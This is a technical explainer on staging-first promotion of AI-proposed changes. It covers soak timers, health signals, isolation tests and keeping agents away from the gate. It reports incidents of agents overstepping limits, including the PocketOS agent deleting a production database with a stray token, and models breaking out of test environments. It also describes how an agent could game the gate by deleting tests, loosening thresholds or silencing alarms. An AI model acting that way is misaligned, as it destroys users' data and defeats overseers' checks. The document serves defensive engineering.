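# Staging-First Promotion of AI-Proposed Changes: Using a Healthy Period as a Gate Before Production

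## What a healthy-period gate is and which AI changes pass through it

Staging-first promotion is a method of releasing changes to a running computer system. A team deploys each change to a separate copy of the system, leaves it running there for a set time, and moves it into live service only if nothing goes wrong during that time. Large software companies built most of the tools for this before AI agents could write or start changes on their own, as they now do.

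Suppose an online shop has an order service that keeps a pool of open connections to its database. An AI agent that monitors response times finds that requests sometimes wait for a connection and proposes raising the limit from 20 connections per copy of the service to 100. This is an *AI-proposed change*, which is a change to code, configuration or infrastructure that an AI agent writes or initiates, whether or not a person approves it. A build server packages the service and its new setting as one fixed version. A pipeline, the software that carries versions from step to step, then deploys that version to the *staging environment*. This is a separate copy of the system that the team has made to resemble *production*, the live system that real users depend on.

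The pipeline then starts an eight-hour timer for the *healthy period*, the time a change must run without a failed health check before it may go further. This is also called soak time or bake time in many tools. Meanwhile, monitoring software collects *health signals*, such as the error rate, response time, memory use and the results of test orders. The *health gate* is the rule that blocks the change until the healthy period and any other conditions are met. Nothing fails, so the pipeline carries out the *promotion*, moving the same tested version from staging to production. It begins with a *canary release*, which runs the change on a small share of production (here one of thirty copies of the service) before the rest. An hour later, all thirty copies have the new limit.

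Three weeks later, a sale makes all thirty copies of the service busy at once. Each copy opens extra connections only when it is busy, so together they now try to open 3,000 connections to a database that accepts 2,000. Orders fail until an engineer performs a *rollback*, returning the service to the version it ran before the change. For those three weeks, the new limit was a *latent fault*, a deployed defect that does no visible harm until particular conditions occur. It was also an *escaped fault*, one that passed the gate and was discovered in production. Staging had only two copies of the service, so it could not have opened more than 200 connections however long the healthy period lasted. The canary raised the possible total in production from 600 to 680, still below the database's limit.

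### Correct, harmless so far, or limited in its damage

The shop's engineers needed to know three separate things about that change, and the eight hours in staging could inform them about only one.

Tests and review are meant to check whether a change is correct. A reviewer might have caught the connection limit by multiplying thirty by a hundred. A sample review checklist from AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, includes an item on whether a change affects resources or limits. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an account by the web-hosting company Vercel of its own practice, divides review into alignment (agreeing on what to build and how) and verification (confirming that the result works). (A PR, or pull request, is a change submitted for merging into shared code.) A healthy period contributes nothing to alignment. If an agent rewrites the shop's tax calculation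 and gets the rate wrong, the service can return wrong totals all day, quickly and without raising errors, and every signal on the list above will look healthy except perhaps a test order whose expected total somebody wrote down beforehand.

The healthy period provides evidence that a change runs without visible harm, and it can reveal problems that tests miss. Vercel's *Agent responsibly*, a talk by one of the company's engineers, gives examples of agent-written changes that look flawless in review. One is a cache whose entries never expire, so it grows until the data store holding it fails. Hours of running might reveal this growth, which would hardly show in a test lasting seconds. Another is a database query that passes its tests but scans every row in production. Waiting helps in this case only if staging has enough rows for the scan to cause problems.

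Stepwise release, which starts with a canary, limits the damage a bad change can do because the change reaches fewer users before a person or an alarm detects the problem. It does not improve the change itself. Teams run into trouble when they let one of these protections substitute for another, for instance by approving a change nobody has read because it will spend the night in staging.

### Where the waiting time came from

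Amazon's developers once spent hours, and sometimes days, managing each release by hand. By June 2020, when Amazon engineer Clare Liguori described the company's practice in an article, automated pipelines had taken over this work. After a colleague approved a change and the developer merged it, the pipeline built it, tested it in several pre-production environments, deployed it to production in stages, and rolled it back if an alarm went off. Normally no one intervened after the merge, and no one watched most deployments.

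Some harm is what Liguori calls "slow burning". It does not appear during the deployment, especially if the service is under low load at the time. A pipeline that moves on as soon as a deployment finishes can spread a fault to several parts of the world before symptoms appear in any of them. Amazon therefore added bake time, during which the pipeline keeps monitoring the alarms before it promotes the change further.

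Amazon put its long waits in production, though. Its pipelines typically hold a change for at least an hour after it reaches the first machine in a stage, and for at least twelve hours after the first regional group. In gamma, the most production-like of its test environments, the new version runs on one machine beside the old one for about thirty minutes to an hour, largely to confirm that the two can coexist. Staging-first promotion moves the long wait to staging, where no customer can be hurt. But Liguori's reason for waiting is stronger there, because slow-developing problems are harder to see under low load, and the traffic in gamma comes from Amazon's own continuous tests.

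Promotion has since become a job for dedicated software such as Kargo, which became open source in 2023. *Continuous Promotion with Kargo*, a guide from Akuity, which sells a paid edition of the tool, distinguishes promotion from deployment. Deployment makes a running system match a desired state, while promotion is the decision whether and when to give the next environment a new desired state. Kargo identifies each version by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so production receives the same bytes that ran in staging even if someone has since moved the version's label. To roll back, Kargo promotes the last version that passed its checks.

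### What agents change, and whether staging can hold a copy

The definition of an AI-proposed change covers both writing and initiating because an AI can do one without the other. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study, models AI-generated code separately from agentic AI. Whether an AI generated the code is a property of the change, while agents act on the release process, diagnosing failed builds and responding to measurements from production. A one-line setting that an agent applies on its own can matter more than a thousand lines that it wrote and a person released.

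Application code is the easiest case because a team can build it and run it in a second environment, and hosting platforms already produce a working copy for every saved change. The copy is seldom complete. At Amazon, for example, a service in staging calls its own team's other services in staging but other teams' services in production.

Infrastructure definitions are files from which tools such as Terraform create servers, networks, storage and access rights. A team can apply the same file in a second cloud account to create a staging copy, at a cost. But some things exist only once, such as an organisation's public domain name and its top-level account policies. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 pull requests that touched infrastructure files between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents' changes were about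 four times larger than people's. Openly labelled agent contributions also created new infrastructure more often, in 34.0% of cases against 21.4% for humans. New infrastructure suits a healthy-period gate badly because nothing uses it at first, so an idle database in staging will look healthy however long the team waits.

Configuration, the settings that a service reads when it starts or while it runs, is hard to test faithfully in staging because a smaller environment often needs different values. Configuration changes can still be staged, and AWS gives them their own pipeline with the same safeguards as code. But a team that adjusts the connection limit to suit staging has not tested the value it will release, and keeping the production value doesn't solve the problem, because the same limit has a different effect in an environment a fifteenth of the size.

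Some configuration also controls the pipeline. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 8,031 of 33,596 agent pull requests, just under a quarter, modified files in YAML, a text format that teams use for many kinds of settings, including the definitions of their build and release steps. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) looked at changes that alter an application and its deployment machinery together. These made up only about 4.5% of agent pull requests from June and July 2025, but they edit part of the system that is supposed to verify them. A staging copy of the application does not protect against that, so the team has to keep the gate's definition where the agent cannot edit it.

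A healthy-period gate is least suited to repairs during incidents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and cloud operations, describes a typical case in which a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, queries logs and measurements, and proposes switching off the new feature or shifting traffic elsewhere. Staging can test switching off the feature, but it can't usefully test the traffic shift because it has no users to move, and it may not contain the condition that caused the slowdown. Waiting eight hours would also leave customers with a broken service for a long time. For urgent fixes, AWS shortens the bake time and sends the change through the usual steps faster, but only after its most senior engineers have scrutinised it and while people actively watch the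 deployment. The evidence for agents is also weaker here. Bilal and colleagues found it comparatively strong for reading systems and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for changing configurations and executing repairs.

Performance tuning covers cache sizes, machine sizes, numbers of parallel workers and the shop's connection limit. A staging copy is easy to set up, but unless the team generates traffic for it, it lacks the load under which a tuning change helps or hurts, so almost any value will pass.

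### Updates to the agent itself

Much published guidance on gating "AI changes" covers new versions of the agent itself, including its model, instructions and tools, rather than the changes this report covers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out four states for an update that an agent generates for itself. The update starts as a frozen candidate, passes an audit, runs as a canary with limited traffic and permissions, and finally becomes the committed configuration. If the canary fails, the agent returns to its previous version, but this does not reverse what it has already done to the outside world.

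Software can detect a bad connection limit by counting refused connections, but people may take weeks to notice that an agent's work has become worse. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) recounts how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes it had made. One of them, an instruction to be less wordy, had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a measured regression. Anthropic promised soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollout for such changes in future. That promise covers changes to the agent that writes the shop's new connection limit, but not the limit itself.

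A team can still apply these requirements from *Evidence-Governed Adoption* to a connection limit: an explicit stop condition, someone with the authority to stop, and a record of exactly which version ran, when, and on how much traffic.

### What AI adds to an old problem

AI agents can change the problem even if their changes are no worse than people's. In 2,645 matched pairs of infrastructure changes, Barrak and colleagues found that agents and humans introduced signs of wasteful design at practically the same rate, 10.4% for agents and 10.3% for humans. This narrow measure covers things like oversized machines and badly organised files, and is a poor guide to outages. Other reasons for concern about agents are stronger.

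One is volume. Vercel announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from fewer than three percent six months earlier, and it again put the share above half in September. Vercel sells infrastructure for agents, and paddo points out that its count includes previews that never reach the public, so the figure measures the share of deployments that agents start, not how many changes reach production. Even so, a fixed waiting period limits how many changes can pass. A staging environment that holds one change at a time for eight hours can pass three a day. To handle more, the team must build more environments, shorten the wait, or let changes share a period, in which case a failed check no longer identifies which change caused it. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists one tempting shortcut, rapid follow-on deployments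 without bake time, among the practices to avoid.

People also read less of each change. On one large repository at Vercel, an AI reviewer now approves more than half of the pull requests, all in categories rated low-risk, with no human reviewer. When nobody has read a change, the healthy period has to catch problems that its designers expected a colleague to catch in review.

An AI agent can also react to a failed gate faster than a human developer, who may not try again until the next day. If the agent has access to the results, it can revise the change and resubmit it within minutes, as often as the pipeline permits. Vercel describes a pass in automated testing as a reflection of the agent's ability to "persuade your pipeline", and an agent can do the same with health checks by fitting its changes to them, even without any intent to deceive. A version that passes on its ninth attempt is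 weaker evidence than one that passes on its first, because the agent has used eight failures to fit the change to whatever the gate measures. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* would treat every revised version as a new candidate, which for a healthy period means restarting the timer. The new version then gets no credit for the hours an earlier one ran, but the agent can still use the results of the earlier failures.

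## Building a staging environment that an agent can safely change

An agent that can revise a failed change and resubmit it within minutes needs a staging environment in which to run each attempt. Nothing the agent does there may reach production, and staging must resemble production closely enough that eight hours without problems is evidence of how the change will behave in production. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in an entry that Tenable's *CM-4(1)* reproduces, requires that activity in the test environment not affect operations and that operational information not leak into the test environment by accident. An organisation can separate the two environments with different hardware or logically, for instance with virtual machines. If it separates them logically, it has to determine how strong that separation must be.

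### How a staging task deleted a production database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request, which erased the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

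Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know it could also delete storage. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect their cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane writes that users could not restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including some that users could limit to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. They also disagree about backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes its backups, while Abdelwahab says that Railway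 also keeps disaster backups offsite and that the deletion only made backups look unavailable. In both accounts, the agent could read a file during a staging task that contained a credential that worked in production.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence, because a language model generates such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the action. His main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The agent already had written rules against destructive commands, and Crane argues that such rules are only advice to a model, so the token system and the software that carries out deletions must enforce them.

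A health gate would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because a gate can only stop changes that go through the pipeline. The agent carried out the deletion directly while working on something else.

### A test for each boundary

A team can test whether staging is isolated by trying to reach production from it with whatever access the agent has. The targets should be worthless objects placed in production for the test, such as an empty volume or a table with one row, so that a successful attempt exposes a missing boundary without harming anything of value. Each attempt also needs a second run with proper production rights, because a refusal might only mean that somebody mistyped the address.

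The first step is to check credentials, because a single one can let the agent past every other boundary. Someone lists every secret the agent could read on its machine, including those in configuration files, command histories and other projects' folders, and tries each against production, starting with a harmless read. Every attempt should fail. This search would have found the PocketOS token. AWS recommends continually comparing the privileges each identity holds with those it uses, and removing the excess. Short-lived tokens also help, because a token left in a forgotten file will expire.

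A team can test network isolation by trying to connect from a staging machine to the production database and other internal services, using the addresses in production's own configuration. Every attempt should fail to connect. A login prompt means that credentials are the only barrier left. AWS advises government agencies to put each important workload in its own cloud account or network and to refuse every connection that isn't explicitly authorised. Outbound internet access needs the same treatment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. It also noted that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

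To check that staging and production share no storage, the team lists the identifier of every disk, database, file store and message queue that each one uses, and looks for any that appear on both lists. Queues are easy to overlook. If the online shop's staging copy reads from the production order queue, it will remove real orders that then never ship. The team can also write a specially marked record in staging and search production for it.

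Backups need two tests. In the first, someone tries to delete a dummy backup, once with the agent's credentials and then with the ordinary production ones. Both attempts should fail, because a backup gives little protection if the same credential can delete both it and the database. In the second, the team restores a real production backup into an empty account that staging can't reach, and times the restore. A delay before deletion gives further protection. When the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request, Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway now applies the same delay to both.

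A staging environment can charge cards, send emails and order parcels through third-party accounts. The shop's staging copy should hold only the test keys that its payment and delivery providers issue. These are safer than a "test mode" setting that the agent can edit, because a test key cannot charge a real card whatever the settings are. To check that staging uses only test keys, the team places an order with a test card and an address it controls, then looks in the providers' live accounts for a charge, a message or a shipment.

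These results go out of date because people add credentials to machines for good reasons and then forget to remove them. The tests therefore have to run on a schedule and after any change to access rules.

### Keeping the agent away from the gate

An agent that already has production permissions can change production directly, without escaping from staging. The *Financial Times* and Amazon have given conflicting accounts of a mid-December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending.

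The *Financial Times*, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, cited four people familiar with the matter. They described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, carry out changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

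The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts nearly agree on access. According to the newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and those engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it later made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that request goes to the engineer who started the task, not to a second person.

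How often this happens at Amazon remains disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents Amazon prepared for a meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. A team can design its own permissions without resolving this dispute, because a role that lets an engineer delete a production environment alone also lets the engineer's agent do so.

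In a staging-first arrangement, the agent may propose changes and deploy them to staging, but only the pipeline holds the production credentials. Named people own the gate's checks, thresholds and timer. If an agent whose task is to ship a change could edit these, it could get the change released by weakening the gate, which is quicker than fixing the change. For example, if its new connection limit made a test order fail, it could delete the test order, raise the error rate that the gate tolerates, or cut the timer from eight hours to eight minutes.

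The separation is easy to get slightly wrong. If the gate's definition sits in the same repository as the application, the pipeline must read it from the protected main branch, not the version under test. Otherwise, a change could include edits to the rules used to judge it. The pipeline should time the healthy period by its own clock. The agent should not have write access to the monitoring system, where it could silence an alarm or submit false measurements, and any required approval must come from an account the agent can't use. An agent could also use emergency access, for which AWS recommends time limits, extra monitoring and controls at least as strict as those on the normal route.

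### How much scrutiny such changes get

Soualhi and Suleiman measured how closely people look at agents' changes that touch deployment machinery. They used two collections of merged pull requests from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. One held 21,855 pull requests, all by agents, and the other held 5,144, split almost evenly between agents and people. They paired each agent pull request that altered both application code and infrastructure files with one that altered only application code. The two came from the same agent, changed a similar number of application files, and matched in programming-language family, part of the codebase and whether they touched tests. This produced 687 pairs in the larger collection and 80 in the smaller.

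In the larger collection, changes that also touched infrastructure took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the others. This gap overstates the typical delay, because the median difference within a pair was only about fifty minutes. A model that adjusted for size and popularity estimated that the infrastructure changes took 3.2 times as long to merge. The smaller collection showed no significant difference, which the authors attribute partly to the small number of pairs and partly to how many of the changes merged without review.

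Those unreviewed merges matter more for the gate. Among agents' matched changes that touched both code and infrastructure, 43.1% in the larger collection and 56.2% in the smaller merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. Only 19.0% of people's comparable changes merged this way. Most of the agents' changes to both code and infrastructure edited the definitions of build and release pipelines, so agents were changing the pipelines that check their own code. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a "circular verification failure".

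The authors also looked at outside contributors who couldn't merge changes themselves. Across all kinds of change, 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. After adjustment, the odds of a review were 63.7% lower for agents.

In this study, "silent" does not have to mean unread, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. The pairs control only for what the authors could measure, and an agent's easy changes may differ from its hard ones in ways that file counts don't capture. The larger collection was also missing the file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests. All the changes date from June and July 2025, when agents were weaker. The authors warn that their results may not carry over to companies with dedicated reliability teams, and they did not measure whether the unreviewed changes caused harm.

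But private companies may not be much stricter. SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, surveyed 1,100 developers, and just 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, according to TechTarget.

Soualhi and Suleiman propose a remedy that takes little effort. A team can switch off automatic merging for any change that touches sensitive folders, such as those holding pipeline definitions, and require approval from at least one person who did not write the change. This does not slow down ordinary application changes.

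### Previewing an action and carrying it out

A person approving an agent's change can review what the agent intends to do or what happened when it did it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, the company's guidance on giving automated workflows more autonomy, treats these as separate steps. A workflow starts by only reporting. In *staged* mode, it then shows the writes it would make, without making them. In *shadow evaluation*, it makes real writes to a safe target outside production, and it writes to production only after that.

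The name of GitHub's staged mode can mislead, because the mode is a preview and involves no staging environment. Shadow evaluation is much closer to what staging means here. Railway's "staged changes" are likewise a list of pending modifications that someone can inspect and discard before deploying.

According to GitHub, a preview is usually enough when the main risk is a bad decision. The shop's new connection limit is an example, since a reviewer could judge it from the numbers alone. Shadow evaluation is for cases where the write itself needs testing, such as checking whether the permissions work, whether simultaneous runs interfere with each other, and whether the resulting state is right. For example, a preview of a new database shows its size and location, but a team has to create the database to find out that the service can't log in to it.

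A healthy period can begin only after a change is applied, because a preview leaves nothing running to monitor. The preview should still come first, even in staging, because it can expose a destructive step before it runs. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the preview. Railway's dashboard offered previews and delays, but the PocketOS agent sent its request to an older interface that had neither.

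GitHub also advises keeping the shadow target thin and disposable. For staging, this is a good reason to rebuild the environment from its definition before each healthy period. An agent's earlier experiments may leave behind a manually installed library or a half-finished database table, and the next change may pass only because that leftover is there. Rebuilding takes time and erases any realistic data that has accumulated, so the team has to be able to reload that data.

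### What staging has to match

Amazon's test environments become progressively more realistic. In Liguori's 2020 article, alpha and beta come before gamma and are for checking that the code works. Their tests cover individual functions and whole sequences, such as creating a resource, waiting until it is ready and then using it. Gamma is also for checking that the team can deploy the code safely.

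Amazon's gamma environment has the same deployment configuration, monitoring and alarms as production, and Amazon runs the same continuous test requests against it as against the live service. It also spans several geographic regions, so faults caused by regional differences may appear there. Running the new and old versions side by side in gamma can reveal, for example, that the new code writes data in a format the old code can't read. Some teams add a short load test before production. Few companies could afford to copy as much of production as Amazon does.

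The following table sets out what a staging environment can match. The costs are relative and will vary with the system.

| What to match | Cost of matching it | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Almost nothing, if the pipeline promotes one package | Staging builds its own package or runs a newer library |
| Configuration | Low, apart from maintaining the necessary exceptions | Different limits and timeouts; features switched on in only one environment |
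| Data shape (how much data, how varied, how untidy) | Moderate to high: storage, plus the work of removing personal details | Thousands of neat records in place of millions, some malformed |
| Hardware | Moderate | Smaller machines, slower disks, another type of processor |
| Number of machines | High, and it grows with production | Two copies of a service in place of thirty; one region in place of several |
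| Dependencies | From nothing for a provider's test mode to a full second copy of a service | Stand-ins that always answer quickly and correctly |
| Traffic | High: software to generate or replay requests, and its upkeep | A thin, steady stream of test requests |

Matching production's software version and configuration costs little, so it is worth doing exactly before spending money on hardware or more machines. Most teams can afford to match production's hardware and number of machines only in part, and the remaining differences can hide faults that appear only when many machines are busy.

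A team can sometimes scale down the limits of the systems around a service to match the size of staging. The shop's production database accepts 2,000 connections from thirty copies of the order service, or about 67 per copy. Staging has two copies, so its database would need a limit of 133 connections to keep the same ratio. The two copies could open at most 40 connections at the old setting of 20 each, but 200 at the proposed setting of 100. With the new setting, test traffic heavy enough to keep both copies busy would make orders fail in staging within minutes, rather than in production three weeks later at the start of a sale. This works only for limits that somebody has thought of, and the team still has to generate the traffic.

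### Where resemblance works against isolation

The most faithful copy of production would use production's own settings, data and partners, but each of these gives the agent a way to reach production. For example, production's configuration file contains its passwords and addresses, so a team that copies the whole file removes staging's isolation. The team has to copy only the ordinary values, replace every secret and address, and keep the list of replacements short enough for someone to check.

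Choosing data for staging also involves a tradeoff between realism and safety. Real customer records have realistic volume and irregularities, such as a thirty-year-old account with no postcode, but copying them into an environment where an agent can read everything is the leak that the government control is meant to prevent. Masked data, in which software has replaced names, addresses and card numbers, is a reasonable compromise, although masking tends to clean up the malformed entries that break programs. Invented data is safer still but usually has even fewer of those entries.

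Live services are the hardest case. Amazon's unit tests, the small tests that run when it builds a package, use simulated versions of other services, which can imitate rare errors on demand. A simulation reflects what its author believes about the real service, so Amazon's later tests call real dependencies to check those beliefs. As noted above, these calls may reach another team's production service. The Amazon team that owns the service can prepare for them, but an outside supplier may not know that an order it receives is a test.

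The shop could decide whether staging uses a live service, a test mode or a simulation for each dependency by asking what the worst possible call would do. Looking up an address changes nothing, so staging can use the live service, with its own credential and a cap on requests so that a runaway test doesn't use up production's allowance. Charging a card moves real money, so staging uses the payment company's test mode, and the team accepts that it will miss some real refusals and delays. The warehouse has no test mode, and a mistaken order would send a van out, so staging gets a simulated warehouse. Each live connection is a deliberate exception to the isolation tests and has only the rights the call needs.

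### A written list of differences

After these decisions, staging differs from production in dozens of ways, most of them known to only one or two people. A mandatory cybersecurity standard, CIP-010, already requires power-grid operators in North America to write down such differences for their most critical control systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it for the United States.

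Under the current version, CIP-010-4, an operator keeps a baseline for each system, which records its operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches. Before a change to that baseline goes into production, the operator must test it, either in a test environment or in production in a way that minimises harm, and make sure that it doesn't weaken the required security controls. The operator must document the results and, if it used a test environment, how that environment differed from production and what the operator did to account for differences in operation. The standard makes exceptions for emergencies and for cases where testing is not technically feasible. A software team can borrow the form of this record, but the standard does not prescribe a healthy period, and its tests concern security controls rather than performance.

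Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commission approved eleven revised standards that accommodate virtualisation, the practice of running several simulated machines on shared hardware. They take effect in 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-010 as one of the two standards with the most operationally significant changes, and notes that operators will have to identify and track shared infrastructure. It is useful to record this infrastructure alongside the differences between staging and production, because the two may differ in every setting and still run on the same physical machine or depend on the same login service. A fault in what they share can spread from one to the other even if they look fully separate on paper.

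For the shop, one entry might read: "Staging runs two copies of the order service, while production runs thirty. This can hide any fault that depends on the total across copies. To compensate, the reviewer multiplies each per-copy limit by thirty and compares the result with the limit of the shared resource." Another might read: "The simulated warehouse always replies within a tenth of a second. This can hide faults caused by slow replies. To compensate, one test each night delays the reply by thirty seconds." Software can draft part of the list by comparing the two environments' settings, but a person has to write what each difference could hide.

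Some entries will have no compensating measure. When FERC (2026) approved the revised standards, it treated alternative mitigation as a fundamental need when an operator claims that a system cannot meet a requirement. A software team is free to write "none" and promote the change anyway. The approver then at least knows that eight healthy hours provided no evidence on that point, and can ask for a smaller first step in production.

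## Setting the health checks, the timer and the promotion rule

Before software can apply a rule like "eight healthy hours in staging", the team has to define which version the hours belong to, which measurements count as healthy, when the timer starts and what resets it. Promotion tools have defaults for some of these, and a team that doesn't check them may end up with a gate that counts every hour in staging, healthy or not.

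### The gate as a set of states

A change at the gate is in one of five states. A version is *deployed* once the pipeline has installed it in staging, although the service may still be starting. It is *running* once every copy of the service has started and the first full set of health signals is good. The timer starts then. One failed health check makes the version *failed*. If it completes the healthy period and serves enough requests, it becomes *eligible*, and it is *promoted* when the pipeline releases it to production.

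Kargo's documentation page *Verifying Freight in a Stage* also distinguishes between deployed and running. (Freight is Kargo's word for a version, and a stage is an environment.) Kargo waits until the application is healthy before it starts any tests, so that it doesn't test a half-started service. Startup needs a time limit, after which the version counts as failed. Otherwise, a version that never finishes starting would hold up every change behind it.

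An eligible version can still fail. Hours may pass before anyone promotes it, and the checks should continue until then.

A failed version is normally not tested again, and the agent's correction enters the gate as a new version. If something other than the version caused the failure, such as somebody restarting the staging database, one of the gate's owners can restart the same version's timer from zero and record why. The agent should not be able to do this itself. If an intermittent fault shows up in half of all eight-hour runs, an agent that may rerun the version twice has a seven-in-eight chance of getting at least one clean run. After a failure, the pipeline should also return staging to the last version that passed. Akuity has added this to the paid edition of Kargo, but in the open-source edition the setting is visible and has no effect.

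In pseudocode, the online shop's rule looks like this:

```
when version V has started in staging:
    state = RUNNING
    healthy_since = now
    requests = 0

every minute, until V is promoted or replaced:
    requests = requests + requests served in the last minute
    if any signal is bad or missing:
        state = FAILED
    if state is RUNNING
       and now - healthy_since >= 8 hours
       and requests >= required_requests:
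        state = ELIGIBLE

to release package P to production:
    require state of V is ELIGIBLE
    require digest(P) == digest(V)
    require every approval that V needs
    require no active alarm in production
    release P
    state = PROMOTED
```

Comparing digests prevents anyone from using one version's eight healthy hours in staging to justify releasing a rebuilt or slightly amended package. The digest has to cover settings as well as code, since a change can consist entirely of a setting, as the shop's does. It excludes only the short list of secrets and addresses that staging replaces.

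The gate includes a request count because a service that nobody calls can stay healthy indefinitely. AWS includes the same condition in its bake time, for example by waiting for at least 100 requests to a particular operation. Counting by operation matters because ten thousand product views provide no evidence about refunds. The rarer the faults the team wants to catch, the more hours and requests it needs to require.

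The condition about production alarms also comes from Amazon. Before any production deployment, the pipeline checks whether the team's systems already have a serious problem, and it can also check for a wider incident in the company. A change could make either one worse or confuse the people trying to fix it.

### Which signals to read

AWS has published an example of an alarm that one of its services might use. The alarm goes off if any of nine measurements crosses its limit: the rate of failed requests, three measures of response time, processor use, memory use, disk use, errors in the logs, and failing health checks.

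The three response times are percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the 50th percentile, nine in ten within the 90th, and 99 in a hundred within the 99th. If two orders in a hundred have to wait for a database connection, the first two figures barely change and the third rises sharply. An average would show the slow orders less clearly because it combines them with the fast ones. But with sixty test orders an hour, a five-minute window contains only five, so its 99th percentile is the slowest of the five, and one slow order could fail the gate. Several hundred requests per window would make the figure useful.

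For resource use, the gate should check growth as well as level. Suppose a new version's memory use starts at 40% and rises by two percentage points an hour. After eight hours it is at 56%, below an alarm set at 80%, so the version passes, even though its memory use would reach 80% after twenty hours. A second check that compares memory use in the last hour with the first would catch the growth.

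Scripted test requests imitate customer actions, such as placing an order every minute, and are the only steady traffic in many staging environments. (Amazon calls them canaries, but they are different from canary releases.) Each test should also compare the response with an answer worked out beforehand. Business results measure whether the service achieves its purpose. In production, the shop would count completed orders per minute, while in staging it can measure the share of test orders that reach the simulated warehouse with the right items and total.

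A change to one service can harm another, so Amazon's teams combine their alarms. The sample aggregate alarm covers three services and the scripted tests, and it goes off if any one of their alarms does. When it does, every deployment the team has in progress in that region rolls back, including those unrelated to the problem.

This rule is blunt, and it suits an unattended gate because nobody has to decide overnight which signal matters. Its drawback is that false alarms can block good versions. Three services with nine measurements each make 27 measurements. If each raised a false alarm once a month, independently of the others, about a quarter of good versions would fail an eight-hour gate.

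### Fixed limits and baselines

*The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, describes a cycle that its engineers recognise. A team sets tight limits, gets too many alerts, and raises or deletes some of the limits to reduce false alarms. Then a real incident goes unnoticed, somebody asks why nobody was monitoring for it, and the team tightens the limits again. Any particular limit is a judgement call, because a complex system always produces some errors and the normal level can change from month to month.

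Slack used to have developers watch dashboards in two-hour shifts while new versions went out. Because each developer did this only every few months, they often told the release team that they weren't confident in their decisions. Slack now uses software called ReleaseBot to deploy its main application 30 to 40 times a day. ReleaseBot ran alongside the developers for three months before taking over, and Slack judged that it caught problems faster and more consistently than they did, though it gives no figures.

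ReleaseBot's main method avoids the question of how many errors are too many. If the old version produced 100 errors a second and the new one also produces 100, the new version has not made things worse. ReleaseBot therefore looks for readings that are unusual compared with the last three hours, using the *z-score*:

z = (reading − recent average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the readings normally vary. In Slack's example, a metric alternates between 1 and 3 for three hours and then jumps to 5.5. The rise is small, but its z-score is about 3.4, which is above the threshold of 3 that Slack uses for most metrics. One breach stops the deployments and prompts an investigation, while several at once justify action before anyone knows the cause.

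Slack's metrics are broader than those in Amazon's sample. They include visits to Slack's public status page and sudden drops in the volume of events on client connections. Staging has no equivalent of the status page metric because it has no customers.

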